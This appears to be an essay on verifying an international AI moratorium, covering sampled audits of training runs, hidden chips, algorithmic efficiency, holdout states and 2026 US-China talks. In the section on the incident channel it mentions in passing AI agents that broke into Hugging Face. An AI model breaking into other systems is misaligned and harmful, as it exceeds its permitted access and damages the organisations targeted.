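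To let inspectors check a training run, the developer could save the model's weights every hour, along with the code and data used in that hour. It would give the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each file, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the file. The inspectors would pick some hours at random, and a computer that both governments trusted would repeat the calculations for those hours. If the results matched the fingerprints, the computer would report only that they matched.

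Suppose a developer had used 5% of the recorded hours for banned work and faked the records for those hours. If inspectors picked 50 hours at random, they would have a 92% chance of picking at least one with a faked record (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). This check works only on computers that the inspectors know about.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, 2025) describes six layers of verification, including security features inside the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. If each layer independently missed half of all cheating, all six together would miss less than 2% of it. In practice, layers would sometimes fail together, for instance if a government frightened its engineers into silence and also bribed the inspectors. Baker warns that developers have yet to build or stress-test some of the technology, and that states could not rely on it without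 significant further progress. In *AI Verification* (2026), Harack argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies, but does not claim that governments can install such tools today.

### A hidden data centre

If a state secretly breaks an agreement, the warning other states get is the time it needs to finish its project minus the time inspectors take to catch it. The IAEA plans its inspections on much the same principle, and checks more often where a state could quickly turn its nuclear material into a bomb.

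Suppose a dangerous AI takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train with today's algorithms. A chip like Nvidia's H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its cooling. Nobody knows how much compute a self-improving AI would really need, but these figures show how the warning changes with the number of chips:

| Chips | Power needed | Time to train the AI | Warning if inspectors take six months to notice |
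|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 4 years | About 3½ years |
| 50,000 | 70 megawatts | 9½ months | 3½ months |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | Just under 5 months | None |

Small sites are slower but easier to hide. Larger ones are more likely to attract attention before they start running, because they need more construction and more power. A state with a lot of ordinary industry could disguise them better. A 70-megawatt site would use about 2% of North Korea's electricity but less than 0.01% of China's. A state could also spread the chips over many buildings and link them, as Chinese researchers have done in tests over long distances.

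The length of the warning therefore depends mainly on how many chips the inspectors have failed to count. If a country owned a million chips when the agreement began and the inspectors missed 5% of them, it could have 50,000 hidden, and the inspectors would get three and a half months' warning. If they missed 1%, it could have 10,000 hidden, and the warning would rise to three and a half years. This is a strong reason to start counting chips long before any treaty. Chips that companies bought years ago and moved several times will be the hardest to trace.

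These numbers are pessimistic in one way, because they leave out the experiments needed to design the model. If the hidden site also had to run those, it would take much longer. But the state might run most of them openly at a legal site, or steal the finished design.

### Algorithms that need less compute

Better algorithms could defeat an agreement even if no state hid any chips. Suppose the treaty caps every training run at 10²⁵ operations, one-fiftieth of what the dangerous AI in the example requires. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a legal run could train that AI after about three and a half years. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, that happens after about 20 months.

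To keep the same margin, governments would have to cut the treaty's cap by two-thirds every year, which would bring it to about 4 × 10²² after five years. A developer would need nearly 10,000 chips to reach the original cap in a month, but only about 40 to reach the final one. Inspectors who had started by watching huge data centres would have to look for a few servers in a university basement.

A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, a forum thread about the plan, objects that the plan would do nothing to stop research that might find much better algorithms. The commenter notes that governments put stricter limits on what nuclear weapons experts may publish. Scher and colleagues' ban on dangerous research would in principle cover this algorithm research, but checking compliance would be far harder than counting chips, because a mathematician can work on a new algorithm alone with a notebook.

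A moratorium would probably slow algorithmic progress too, because a cap on compute would limit researchers' experiments. Published research could then give governments several years of warning, enough time to change the cap, but a secret breakthrough might give them none. The amount of warning would depend on how much research was public and whether the people who made a discovery were willing to report it.

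### A state that refuses to join

A state outside the agreement would not have to hide its work, but it would need chips. A country with 2,000 chips would take about 20 years to train the AI in the example with today's algorithms. If the algorithms' efficiency tripled each year for three years, the same chips could then train it in under nine months. Members therefore could not assume that a state that looked harmless when they signed would remain so.

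If a state outside the agreement had to import its chips, members could refuse to sell to it and watch for smuggling. They could also stop publishing their best algorithms. These steps should give members years of warning if every country in the chip supply chain cooperated. A state that could make its own advanced chips would be much harder to contain, so an agreement that left out China or the United States would have little value.

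Members could offer outsiders access to useful AI, protection from attack, or a share of the profits. MacAskill's terms for states that pause are one such offer. Smaller states might accept, because most have little chance of winning the race. But North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, so members would also need a plan for a state that preferred independence to any offer.

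A large member that left the treaty could be more dangerous than an outsider. It could train the AI in about two weeks with a million chips it had legally kept for other purposes. Requiring three months' notice would help only if the departing state obeyed the rule. Chips with built-in locks might give more protection if they ran large training jobs only while both countries regularly renewed their permission. Without such locks, the main deterrent would be that the other side could restart its own project just as quickly.

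### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they have not agreed to limit its development.

After Trump and Xi met in May 2026, China announced that the two governments would hold talks on AI, but the Center for Strategic and International Studies noted that the White House had not confirmed this. By September the two sides were holding talks, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive. Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the first round, according to Taiwan's United Daily News.

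Trump and Xi then met in Washington. The two governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and promised to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Ben Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

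The channel could be useful even without a slowdown. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, a prompt warning from Washington might have stopped Beijing from treating the break-in as an American operation. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A company would also have to tell its own government first, and that government would then have to admit the failure to its main rival.

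On 10 November Bessent gave more detail about the talks, saying he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

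Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their governments gave different accounts of what they had agreed. Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which follows China's official news agency, reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. China's foreign ministry did not mention any limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

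Trump also told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" on AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day he promised "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when the countries would negotiate them. On the same trip he had told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

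| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI incident channel | Agreed | Agreed | A commitment, but without public rules |
| Further talks on AI | Agreed | Agreed | A commitment to meet |
| Military AI | Humans must take part in major operations | AI must stay under human control | Statements, with no agreed text |
| Guardrails | Trump and Xi will set some together | Both countries should guard against safety risks | Statements, with no agreed content |
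| Slower development | No promise | No promise | Nothing agreed |

A rule requiring people to take part in military decisions would be worthwhile, particularly for nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that people must control the decision to use them. But the rule would not slow research, and compliance would be hard to check. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each attack. In late November, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

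The two governments set the next round of AI talks for 27 November. The presidents were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told CBS News that a coordinated slowdown might be the wrong way to approach China's companies and government. She suggested starting with cybersecurity, preventing terrorists from misusing AI, and low-level government talks about technical details.

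Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls another approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks for its own security, whatever the other did. This would need no inspectors and could begin at once. It suits precautions that require little sacrifice, such as monitors that catch an AI breaking into other computers. A state that thought it needed to stop for two years would still want to know that its rival had stopped too. The low-level talks that Ng proposes could help if the two countries used them to test ways of counting chips, perhaps at one data centre in each.
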